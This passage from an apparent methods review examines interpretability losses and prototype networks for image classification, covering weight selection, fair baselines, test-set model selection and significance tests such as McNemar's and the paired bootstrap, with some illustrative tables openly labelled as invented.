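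An interpretability loss is a softer version of this restriction. If a network minimises cross-entropy plus λ times the interpretability loss, any network with a lower cross-entropy must have a higher interpretability loss, since otherwise its total would be lower. Each λ therefore acts as an upper limit on the interpretability loss, and raising λ tightens the limit. This doesn't fully match the theory, because Dziugaite and colleagues assume that the judgement of what is interpretable doesn't depend on the training images, whereas an attention-alignment loss scores the maps of those images. They leave that case as an open problem.

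### Is a trade-off inevitable?

Many researchers have thought that interpretable models must give up some accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). The usual reasoning is that the world is complicated, so a model simple enough to understand will miss something.

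Two papers give evidence for this view. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that sums one function per variable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes networks that learn concepts without concept labels as especially prone to a trade-off, because training regularises the concepts heavily.

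Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She criticises a well-known graph from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises. The graph is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

Her own argument starts from the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least four simple models with nearly the best accuracy.

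Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with data on loan applicants. Seven kinds of model had mean accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, with standard deviations of around 2 points across test folds. The most accurate was an interpretable additive model, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%.

The argument is weaker for photographs. Two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict defaults very well and many models are about equally accurate (the Rashomon effect). A photograph usually determines its own label, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin (2025) acknowledges that the Rashomon effect may be smaller in problems without such noise, and that very complex networks dominate computer vision. Her main evidence from images in 2018 was that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based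 on. ProtoPNet, which she helped develop, matches DenseNet-121 on bird images but loses more than 3 points of accuracy with ResNet backbones.

However, an attention-alignment loss doesn't require a simple model. The network keeps its size and architecture, and training only has to find parameter settings that make it rely on the bird. Large networks can reach almost the same accuracy with many different settings, so such settings may well exist even when the labels contain no noise. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) reports a similar result for a convolutional network trained on physics data, where a stronger sparsity penalty simplified the internal representation and left accuracy essentially constant.

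In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) treats a model as accurate if its loss is within ε of the best, and holds that a trade-off exists only if no accurate model is interpretable. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on ε. An interpretable classifier that is 0.3 points below the best is accurate enough if the user tolerates a drop of 0.5 points, but not if the user tolerates only 0.1.

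### Why the first improvement is cheap

A model with a single parameter w shows how λ divides the effort between the two losses. Let the classification loss be ½(w − 0)², which is lowest at w = 0, and the interpretability loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12 w^2+\lambda\,\tfrac12(w-1)^2$$

The derivative is w + λ(w − 1), which is zero at w = λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | w | Classification loss | Interpretability loss |
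|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.490 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.413 | 0.004 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the interpretability loss by 0.087 and raises the classification loss by only 0.004. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowers the interpretability loss by 0.121 but raises the classification loss by 0.288.

A small first step away from the minimum of the classification loss barely raises that loss, because it is flat there. The same step noticeably lowers the interpretability loss, which still has a slope at that point. This is true of any pair of smooth losses that meets the same condition.

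At each minimum, lowering the interpretability loss by another small amount raises the classification loss by λ times that amount. Rudin interprets λ in the same way for decision trees, where a value of 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one leaf.

All of this concerns only the training loss. The loss on new images may be lowest at a different w, for example at w = 0.2 if the network overfits at w = 0. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 would then improve performance on new images, and raising it further would undo the gain. Some prototype networks seem to behave like this. ST-ProtoPNet was less accurate when both of its extra losses had a weight of zero, and *Beyond Patches* (2025) reports that another prototype network's accuracy peaked at intermediate weights, although it changed little over a wide range.

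The useful range of λ depends on the scale and shape of both losses. If the classification loss in the example were 100 times flatter, λ = 0.1 would move w to 0.91 instead of 0.09. Summing a penalty over the cells of a 7 × 7 map instead of averaging it makes the penalty 49 times larger, so λ must be 49 times smaller to have the same effect.

A weight from one paper is a poor guide to the weight for another loss, and sometimes even for another dataset. Hong and colleagues used cross-validation to weight the two extra terms in their classifier's loss, and chose 0.1 for VLCS and 0.2 for Terra Incognita. Linsley and colleagues got their best agreement with people at λ = 6.

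### Eleven weights on chest X-rays

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, ran one of the most detailed sweeps of an attention-alignment loss. They used 15,000 chest X-rays from the VinDr-CXR dataset, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They used 12,000 images for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing.

One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so the loss treats each separately. For every abnormality present, the program computes a Grad-CAM map, rescales it to the range 0 to 1 and keeps values of at least 0.5. The penalty is the share of this saliency outside the boxes for that abnormality. Highlighting a box around a lung problem therefore doesn't lower the penalty for an enlarged heart. The program averages the penalties first within each abnormality and then across abnormalities, so that common ones don't outweigh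 rare ones. Like the Energy loss, this penalty doesn't require the map to fill the box.

Faruqui and Dubey trained each of four networks once at every weight λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. EfficientNet-B1 is a convolutional network and the other three are transformers. The table gives micro-F1, which pools the yes-or-no decisions for all 14 abnormalities before computing F1, and the share of total saliency inside the correct boxes.

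| Network | F1, λ = 0 | F1, λ = 1 | Saliency in boxes, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Highest at any λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.562 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.552 |
| Swin-B | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.570 |

F1 is more informative than accuracy here because 1,060 of the 1,500 test images show none of the abnormalities. A classifier that always predicted no abnormalities would get all 14 labels right on 70.7% of the images, compared with 71.5% for ViT-B/16 trained without the interpretability loss.

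The smallest nonzero weight tested, λ = 0.1, produced between 74% and 85% of the largest improvement in the maps at any weight, depending on the network. The grid included no weights between 0 and 0.1, so a much smaller weight might have worked nearly as well.

The effect on classification is less clear. From λ = 0 to λ = 1, F1 rose for three networks and fell for one, with changes between −0.014 and +0.037. But each network's F1 also varied by roughly 0.02 to 0.04 across the ten nonzero weights. With a single run per weight, most of these changes could be random variation. To their credit, Faruqui and Dubey compared λ = 0 with the maximum weight, which they had fixed in advance, rather than with whichever of the ten gave the best F1.

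The sweep gives some support to Rudin's side of the dispute. Networks with similar F1 scores differed greatly in where their saliency fell, as one would expect if many nearly equally good networks exist. However, the evidence is limited to Grad-CAM, because Faruqui and Dubey used it both to train the networks and to measure the improvement. They note that better alignment doesn't establish that the highlighted regions caused the predictions.

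At λ = 1, ViT-B/32 found 68.8% of abnormalities, up from 59.4% without the loss, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 67.5% to 56.1%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 also made its maps worse.

The choice of interpretability measure can change which weight looks best. In their earlier work on the same dataset, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, each to detect one of seven diseases. As λ rose from 0.25 to 1, the share of all saliency inside the boxes increased, but the share of the brightest half of the map inside the boxes decreased, as did the number of boxes the maps reached. Median accuracy stayed about the same, while mean accuracy fell slightly and results varied more, so a few networks did much worse at high weights.

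### How to choose a weight

The first step is a sweep of the weight λ on a logarithmic scale, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Equal steps between 0 and 1 put most runs where results change little and can miss the useful range. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that, in a different kind of model, an alignment loss had almost no effect at weights below 0.0001 and produced useless solutions above 0.001. A sweep from 0.1 to 1 would therefore have missed the useful range in that case.

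To choose which values of λ to sweep, a researcher can compare the sizes of the two losses' gradients partway through a short training run. The λ that makes them about equal is a reasonable centre for the sweep. Once a coarse sweep has narrowed the range, it is usually enough to add a few intermediate values, such as 0.03 and 0.3, so that neighbouring values differ by a factor of about three.

The next step is to plot validation accuracy against an interpretability measure, with one point for each λ. The measure should match the purpose of the loss and preferably not be the loss itself. If the goal is to stop a network from using the background, accuracy on birds with swapped backgrounds is a better measure than the Grad-CAM map trained by the loss. The invented results below are for a bird classifier.

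| λ | Validation accuracy (%) | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 62 |
| 0.001 | 84.1 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 84.2 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 75 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 77 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 58 |

If the researcher has decided in advance to accept a drop in accuracy of up to 0.5 points, the best choice is λ = 0.1, which has the highest accuracy on swapped backgrounds within that limit. A researcher who will accept no drop would choose λ = 0.01. Someone who expects unusual backgrounds in practice might reasonably prefer λ = 1.

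Rao and colleagues used a version of this procedure. They trained each configuration with three weights, measured every saved checkpoint on validation images, and kept only the Pareto-dominant ones, meaning those that no other checkpoint matched or beat on every measure. They then tested all of these. Including checkpoints from different epochs gives a fuller curve without extra training.

A single combined score is less helpful. *Learning to Look* (2025) searched for the best λ and training schedule with a score that included 1 minus the attention loss. Because the attention loss could exceed 1, a network with good accuracy could still score near zero, as the paper notes. A combined score also sets the relative weight of accuracy and interpretability without showing it to the reader.

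Choosing the weight by validation accuracy can make it too small if the validation images share misleading clues with the training images. In the version of Waterbirds that Rao and colleagues used, the background predicts the bird's class in every training and validation image, but not in the test images. Validation accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer a network that ignores the background. Yet the Energy loss raised test accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. Researchers who suspect such a clue need some validation images in which it doesn't predict the class.

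### Signs of a bad weight

If λ is too small, the interpretability measure stays at its baseline value, as at λ = 0.001 in the invented table. A paper that reports unchanged accuracy at such a weight has not shown that the loss can improve interpretability without reducing accuracy.

If λ is too large, cross-entropy usually stays high even on the training images. This distinguishes an overly strong loss from ordinary overfitting, in which the network does well on the training images and poorly on new ones. Accuracy may also collapse for only some classes, which average accuracy can hide. *FACE* (2025), which uses a similar penalty to extract concepts from image classifiers, found sharp drops for cassette players, chainsaws and churches at weights of 1,000 or more, while other classes hardly changed.

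A very low interpretability loss can be a sign that the features are uninformative. In the vision-language example, the strongest weights produced features that were active for every input, which satisfied the alignment loss perfectly but carried no information. Researchers should therefore look at some maps or prototypes at each weight, including those of images from different classes, to check that they still differ.

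The clearest sign is a point that is worse on both axes, like λ = 10 in the table. If training always found the exact minimum, this couldn't happen to the two training losses. Let C₁ and I₁ be the classification and interpretability losses at the minimum for λ₁, and C₂ and I₂ those for a larger weight λ₂. Each pair minimises its own total, so

$$C_1+\lambda_1I_1\le C_2+\lambda_1I_2,\qquad C_2+\lambda_2I_2\le C_1+\lambda_2I_1$$

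Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(I₂ − I₁) ≤ 0, so the interpretability loss can't rise when λ does. If it does rise on the training images, the optimiser has failed to find the minimum, and a lower learning rate or a gradual increase in λ may help. If it rises only on new images, the network has probably learned good maps for the training images that don't generalise. For a case like ViT-B/32 at λ = 1, comparing the training losses at neighbouring values of λ and repeating the run would help to distinguish these explanations from chance.

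After choosing λ on validation images, the researcher should run the test for every weight in the sweep and publish the whole curve with the chosen point marked. Readers who would accept more or less accuracy loss can then pick a different weight. They can also see whether nearby weights perform similarly or the chosen one is a lucky spike.

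## Building a fair baseline

The baseline for an attention-alignment loss is the λ = 0 run from the same sweep. Setting every extra loss weight to zero doesn't produce a baseline for a prototype network, because the prototype layer is still there. Researchers therefore train an ordinary network separately or copy its accuracy from an older paper, and the two networks often differ in more than the prototypes.

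### What has to match

Each mismatch in the table makes the interpretable model look better than it is. The reverse mismatch makes it look worse.

| Condition | Mismatch that favours the interpretable model | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | It has a newer or larger backbone | The paper lists each method's best result, whatever the backbone |
| Pretraining data | Its backbone has already learned from images like the test images | One backbone's accuracy is out of line with its size, or the supplement names a second pretraining dataset |
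| Cropping | It gets images cropped to the object and the baseline gets full images | Labels such as "bb" and "full", or baseline figures identical to those of a paper with different cropping |
| Augmentation | Only its training images vary enough to limit overfitting | The paper describes augmentation only for the new model |
| Resolution | It gets larger images or a finer grid of features | The image size and the grid size, such as 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 |
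| Training length | It trains until accuracy levels off and the baseline stops early | Epochs multiplied by the copies of each image, plus any extra stages |
| Tuning budget | Researchers try many settings for it and one for the baseline | The number of runs per model, or silence about tuning the baseline |
| Selection rule | Researchers pick its best run by test accuracy and don't do the same for the baseline | No validation set in the paper or the code |

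Cropping bird photographs has a large effect on accuracy. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) lists seven methods with results on both cropped and full images, and accuracy was 1.0 to 7.5 points higher with cropping. Cropping the test images also requires someone to draw a box around every bird, which a user may not want to do.

Epoch counts can understate how much training a model received. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's training set contains 30 altered copies of each photograph, so one epoch amounts to 30 passes through the original images. ProtoPNet's code also refits the last layer five times, for 20 epochs each time.

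An old baseline can be weak even when its conditions look the same as a newer one's. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) trained ordinary networks on CUB-200-2011 with ImageNet pretraining, 100 epochs, and mirror images as the only augmentation. Their ResNet-34 scored 82.3%, the same as the baseline that Chen and colleagues used for ProtoPNet. But their ResNet-152 scored 86.2%, compared with 81.5% for the ProtoPNet baseline, and their VGG19 scored 81.2%, compared with 75.1%. Cropping can't explain these gains, because Chen and colleagues also cropped their images.

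Tan and colleagues' VGG19 beat the VGG19 ProtoPNet by 3.2 points. Their method needs an averaging head, so their VGG19 presumably had one in place of its usual large head. The result supports the idea that removing the large head contributed to ProtoPNet's apparent advantage with VGG backbones, although the training recipe also differed.

Better baselines also shrink the gains of later prototype networks. With their feature-alignment loss, Huang and colleagues' networks beat Chen and colleagues' baselines by an average of 4.4 points over five backbones, but beat Tan and colleagues' stronger baselines by only 0.8 points.

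### ProtoPNeXt

Prototype networks have many settings, and a new design often gets more tuning than the older one it replaces. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, tested how much this matters. They built ProtoPNeXt, a common framework for training prototype networks, and compared three designs:

- the original ProtoPNet, which uses Euclidean distance
- ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors
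- a network with deformable prototypes, whose parts can shift to fit the pose of the bird, based on the design by Donnelly and colleagues.

Willard and colleagues trained each design on six backbones with uncropped CUB-200-2011 images, holding out 10% of the training images for validation. They chose settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. The settings included the learning rate, loss weights and number of prototypes per species. Each search was limited to 12 computational days, with four networks training at a time for three days.

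Cosine similarity made the biggest difference. On every backbone, a cosine network with the initial settings was more accurate than the best Euclidean network from the search. After tuning, the cosine networks with rigid prototypes were 1.5 to 5.3 points more accurate than the original ProtoPNet as retrained by Donnelly and colleagues. On average, this gain is two-thirds of the improvement they reported for their deformable design.

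Willard and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and systematic tuning are enough for state-of-the-art accuracy. This held for ResNet-50, where their rigid network matched the 86.4% accuracy of Donnelly and colleagues' deformable network. On the other five backbones, the rigid network was 0.5 to 3.5 points less accurate, perhaps partly because it was trained on 10% fewer images. Still, much of the published progress since ProtoPNet may come from the similarity function and better tuning rather than from the more elaborate ideas in each paper.

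The study doesn't show whether prototypes reduce accuracy, because only the prototype networks received 12 days of tuning. The baseline figures for ordinary networks are identical to those of Donnelly and colleagues, and similar tuning might well have improved them too.

### Tuning for interpretability as well

On three of the backbones, Willard and colleagues repeated the search, this time to maximize the product of accuracy and a prototype score. The score is the average of three measures: how few prototypes the network uses, and the consistency and resistance to noise that Huang and colleagues measured. They took the network with the best validation accuracy from each search. Compared with tuning for accuracy alone, test accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points, averaging −0.2. The prototype score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points.

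The accuracy loss is larger if the final choice also takes interpretability into account. When Willard and colleagues picked the rigid networks with the best combined result, the prototype scores were 85.6 to 87.8, compared with 50.6 to 67.6 for the networks tuned and chosen for accuracy. But accuracy was 2.6 to 4.3 points lower. A researcher could therefore use the same search to report almost no accuracy loss or a substantial one, depending on which network they choose.

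### Choosing a model on the test set

A researcher who trains many networks and reports the highest test accuracy will usually overstate that network's true accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose the networks are equally good and their test accuracies vary independently around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of ten scores will then be about 0.8 points too high on average, and the highest of 100 about 1.3 points.

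Willard and colleagues report results under both rules. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the networks with the best validation accuracy and of those with the best test accuracy.

| Backbone | Rigid, chosen on validation | Rigid, chosen on test | Deformable, chosen on validation | Deformable, chosen on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
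| ResNet-34 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| VGG-16 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| VGG-19 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 75.9 |

(The summary table in the paper swaps the DenseNet and VGG labels. It lists 77.6% against 75.5% under VGG-16, but these figures belong to DenseNet-121. It lists 75.9% against 74.1% under DenseNet-161, but these belong to VGG-19, and they compare a deformable network with a rigid one.)

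Choosing the network on the test set instead of the validation set raised test accuracy in all 12 pairs, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. The average gain was 1.1 points, or about 62 photographs. Some of this gain may be real. The validation set has only about 600 photographs, too few to identify the best network reliably, so using the much larger test set may have led to a better choice. The average inflation is therefore probably less than 1.1 points.

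The 87.0% for ResNet-50 was the highest accuracy of any single prototype network on uncropped birds, but under the validation rule it only ties with the result from Donnelly and colleagues. Willard and colleagues report the higher figure because earlier papers had no separate validation set. This makes the comparison with those papers fairer, but it doesn't make 87.0% a better estimate of the network's accuracy.

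Carmichael and colleagues found the same problem in ProtoPNet's published code. The training program repeatedly measures accuracy on the test set and saves copies of the network with their test accuracy in the file names. They report that test accuracy also influenced when training stopped. None of the published code they examined for ProtoPNet's image-classification successors used a validation set either, partly because some of it was derived from the original. The researchers came close to ProtoPNet's reported accuracies but couldn't reproduce them. Readers can often check for this problem by looking at which images the training loop uses to decide what to save.

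Much of the bias from choosing a model on the test set cancels out if researchers choose the baseline the same way, from a similar number of runs. It doesn't cancel out if they compare the best of 100 prototype networks with a single ordinary network.

To evaluate their own network, PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues held out 10% of the training images and averaged the results of ten runs. With a VGG19 backbone, it reached 80.1% accuracy on uncropped bird images. Their listed settings give the cluster and separation losses zero weight, so a prototype network can apparently reach this accuracy without either loss. Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but their main comparison includes only other prototype networks, each represented by its best published result. It would also need to include an ordinary network to show whether interpretability reduces accuracy.

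### Retrained baselines in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies retrain the models they compare. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and a prototype-based version with the same augmentation, and chose each model's decision threshold on validation images. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate, at 95.9%.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) compared ProtoPNet with a ResNet18 on images of breast masses, selecting both models on validation data. It tuned ProtoPNet by random search with five-fold cross-validation. The first two configurations had mean accuracies of 71.8% and 75.3%, although results also varied by several points between folds. A researcher who tried only one configuration could have reached a quite different conclusion about how much prototypes reduce accuracy.

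Other studies compare prototype networks under more similar conditions. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, reimplemented three of them in one library, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) adopted ProtoPNeXt's tuning method and cosine similarity. Zhu and colleagues trained several designs on the same DINOv2 backbone, a modern vision transformer. In their two example images, the original ProtoPNet mostly highlighted the background, so using the same backbone may still disadvantage a design whose settings were meant for another kind of network.

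It also helps to reproduce a published baseline before changing anything. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) did this with a DenseNet-121, whose mean score over three runs was 0.798, within the study's tolerance of 0.01 of the 0.805 to 0.807 reported in two earlier papers. The study also repeated an earlier experiment with five levels of augmentation and found that the published differences among the top three were too small to distinguish from zero. A tolerance of 0.01 is reasonable for catching serious errors, but a new loss often changes accuracy by less than that, so it should be compared with the reproduced baseline, not the published one.

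### Auditing a table

Donnelly and colleagues report that their deformable network was more accurate than the ordinary network on every backbone. These are their results on uncropped birds, in per cent, with four-part prototypes in the deformable network.

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Deformable | Deformable minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 75.7 | +4.8 |
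| VGG19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.0 | +4.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 | +7.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 79.6 | +0.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 79.0 | +0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 81.2 | +1.2 |

The average gain is 2.9 points. Donnelly and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet on full images instead of copying its results on cropped ones.

Both prototype networks are 6.8 points more accurate with a ResNet-50 backbone than with the much deeper ResNet-152, while the ordinary ResNet-50 is 0.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-152. According to the setup section, the ResNet-50 backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs labelled by species, and all the others on ImageNet, which likely explains the difference. The ordinary ResNet-50 probably started from ImageNet, since its accuracy should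 also have jumped if it had started from iNaturalist. In that case, most of the 7.7 points come from pretraining. ProtoPNeXt has the same problem, because it uses the same baseline figure and also starts its ResNet-50 from iNaturalist.

The missing baseline is easy to train. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes one that starts with a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, replaces its 5,089-class head with average pooling and a linear layer for the 200 bird species, and trains only that layer. Without the ResNet-50 row, the average gain in the table falls to 2.1 points.

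The VGG baselines look weak. PixPNet's VGG19 scored 80.1% on full images, 8.8 points more than the ordinary VGG19 in the table, but Tan and colleagues got 81.2% from an ordinary VGG19. If we also exclude the two VGG rows, the average gain is 0.8 points, or about 46 bird images.

Even the remaining gain may not come from the prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues enlarged their network's feature grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, but they don't mention doing so for the baseline. They also trained their network with a modified cross-entropy that makes the classes harder to separate during training, which the baseline could have used too. Their published code has no validation set, according to Carmichael and colleagues. In ProtoPNeXt, selecting on the test set instead of a validation set changed accuracy by 1.1 points on average, which is more than the remaining gain.

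The same paper includes a much fairer test of one interpretability loss, an orthogonality loss on the prototype parts. Donnelly and colleagues compared three versions of their ResNet-50 network with and without this loss, keeping everything else the same. Adding the loss raised accuracy from 86.2% to 86.4% without deformations and left it at 86.4% with them. When they also removed the modification to cross-entropy, adding the loss lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 85.2%.

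## Testing an accuracy difference on one test set

Even with a fair baseline, a small gain in accuracy may depend on which images happened to be in the test set. To check this, a researcher treats the two trained networks as fixed and the test images as a random sample from a much larger population of similar images, then tests whether the networks would be equally accurate on the whole population.

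*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) distinguishes comparing two trained classifiers from comparing two learning algorithms to find which usually produces the better classifier. It lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test images, the choice of training images, random choices during training, and wrong labels. Testing one pair of networks on one set of images accounts only for the first. A significant result is therefore evidence that one trained network is better than the other, but not that the interpretability loss would help again with a different random seed.

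### Standard errors

The standard error of a measured accuracy is the typical size of its chance deviation from the true value. For an accuracy p on n independent test images, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The ResNet18 baseline of Ignesti and colleagues classified 94.82% of the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images correctly. This accuracy has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from 94.39% to 95.25%. The best Batch-CAM result, 94.99%, is well inside this interval.

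The gain itself has a larger standard error, because both accuracies are uncertain. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, it would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}=0.31\text{ points}$$

The gain of 0.17 points is 0.55 standard errors (z = 0.55). The p-value is 0.58, so two equally accurate networks would differ by at least this much 58% of the time. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05, or equivalently if z is beyond ±1.96.

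Both networks are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the test set contains many blurry images of coats, both accuracies fall and the difference hardly changes. The unpaired formula does not account for this, so it usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference. When Dietterich tried the unpaired test on real learning algorithms, it rarely detected a difference that did not exist, but it often missed real ones.

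### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant images, which one network classifies correctly and the other does not. Ignesti and colleagues report the totals in the table below but not the four counts inside it, which are assumed here for illustration.

| | Batch-CAM correct | Batch-CAM wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct | 9,340 | 142 | 9,482 |
| Baseline wrong | 159 | 359 | 518 |
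| Total | 9,499 | 501 | 10,000 |

The networks are both right or both wrong on 9,699 images, which contribute nothing to the difference. The gain of 17 images comes entirely from the other 301, of which Batch-CAM wins 159 and loses 142. If the two networks were equally accurate, each discordant image would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With b wins and c losses, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, its standard error is about √(b + c)/n, and

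$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{17}{\sqrt{301}}=0.98$$

The standard error is now 0.17 points instead of 0.31, but the gain is still not significant (p = 0.33).

The z formula approximates coin tosses with a smooth bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few of them. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly:

$$p=2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big(\frac12\Big)^{b+c}$$

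where a result above 1 counts as 1. For 10 wins and 2 losses, this gives 2 × (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 = 0.039, while the z formula gives 0.021. Dietterich uses a corrected approximation,

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

which is significant at 5% if it exceeds 3.84. Here it is 49/12 = 4.08, or p = 0.043, much closer to the exact value.

With very few discordant images, the choice of formula can decide whether a difference is significant. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, use the uncorrected formula in a one-sided test and conclude that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse. This holds only if there are exactly four discordant images and all favour the same classifier. But four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads 6.25% of the time, so the exact one-sided test doesn't reach significance at the 5% level. The two-sided exact test needs at least six discordant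 images, all favouring the same classifier.

*Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant cases and the corrected approximation otherwise. Software can compute the exact test instantly even for hundreds of images, so there is little reason to switch to the approximation. However, the exact test tends to give p-values that are somewhat too large. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) therefore uses the mid-p version instead, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 10 wins and 2 losses, mid-p is 0.022. The mid-p test detects more real differences but, unlike the exact test, doesn't guarantee that the false alarm rate stays below 5%.

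Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when each algorithm can be run only once. When ten runs are feasible, he prefers a test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, because it also measures variation due to the training images. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) also recommends McNemar's test over the unpaired test. The free Python library MLxtend includes McNemar's test.

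### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test gives a p-value, but readers usually also want to know how large the difference could be. The paired bootstrap estimates this by simulating new test sets from the old one:

1. Draw 10,000 images at random from the 10,000 test images, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both networks' accuracies on this sample and subtract one from the other.
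3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

With the assumed counts above, the interval would run from about −0.17 to +0.51 points. Both networks must be scored on the same resampled images, because drawing a separate sample for each would discard the pairing and widen the interval to about −0.44 to +0.78 points.

The bootstrap and McNemar's test seldom disagree about accuracy, because both depend on the discordant images, which only one of the two classifiers gets right. *SudoBench* (2026), which uses both to compare AI agents, describes them as characterising the same underlying effect. Unlike McNemar's test, the bootstrap works for measures such as F1, which aren't simple averages over images.

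Both methods assume that the test images are independent. If a test set has several X-rays per patient, the researcher should resample patients instead of X-rays. MNIST's test digits aren't fully independent either. Yadav and Bottou traced nearly half of them to 48 writers, although these digits are neat and cause few errors.

### The Fashion-MNIST gain

The result of McNemar's test depends on the number of discordant images, which Ignesti and colleagues don't report. Given their accuracies, the number could be as low as 17, if Batch-CAM corrected 17 errors and made no new ones, or as high as 1,019, if the two networks had no errors in common. The table shows the test's result for a gain of 17 images at several assumed counts.

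| Discordant images | Batch-CAM wins | Batch-CAM losses | z | Approximate p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 0 | 4.12 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| 67 | 42 | 25 | 2.08 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| 75 | 46 | 29 | 1.96 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 151 | 84 | 67 | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 301 | 159 | 142 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1,019 | 518 | 501 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The gain is significant at the 5% level only if about 75 or fewer images are discordant, or 67 or fewer by the exact test. With 75 discordant images, the two networks would share 472 of the baseline's 518 errors.

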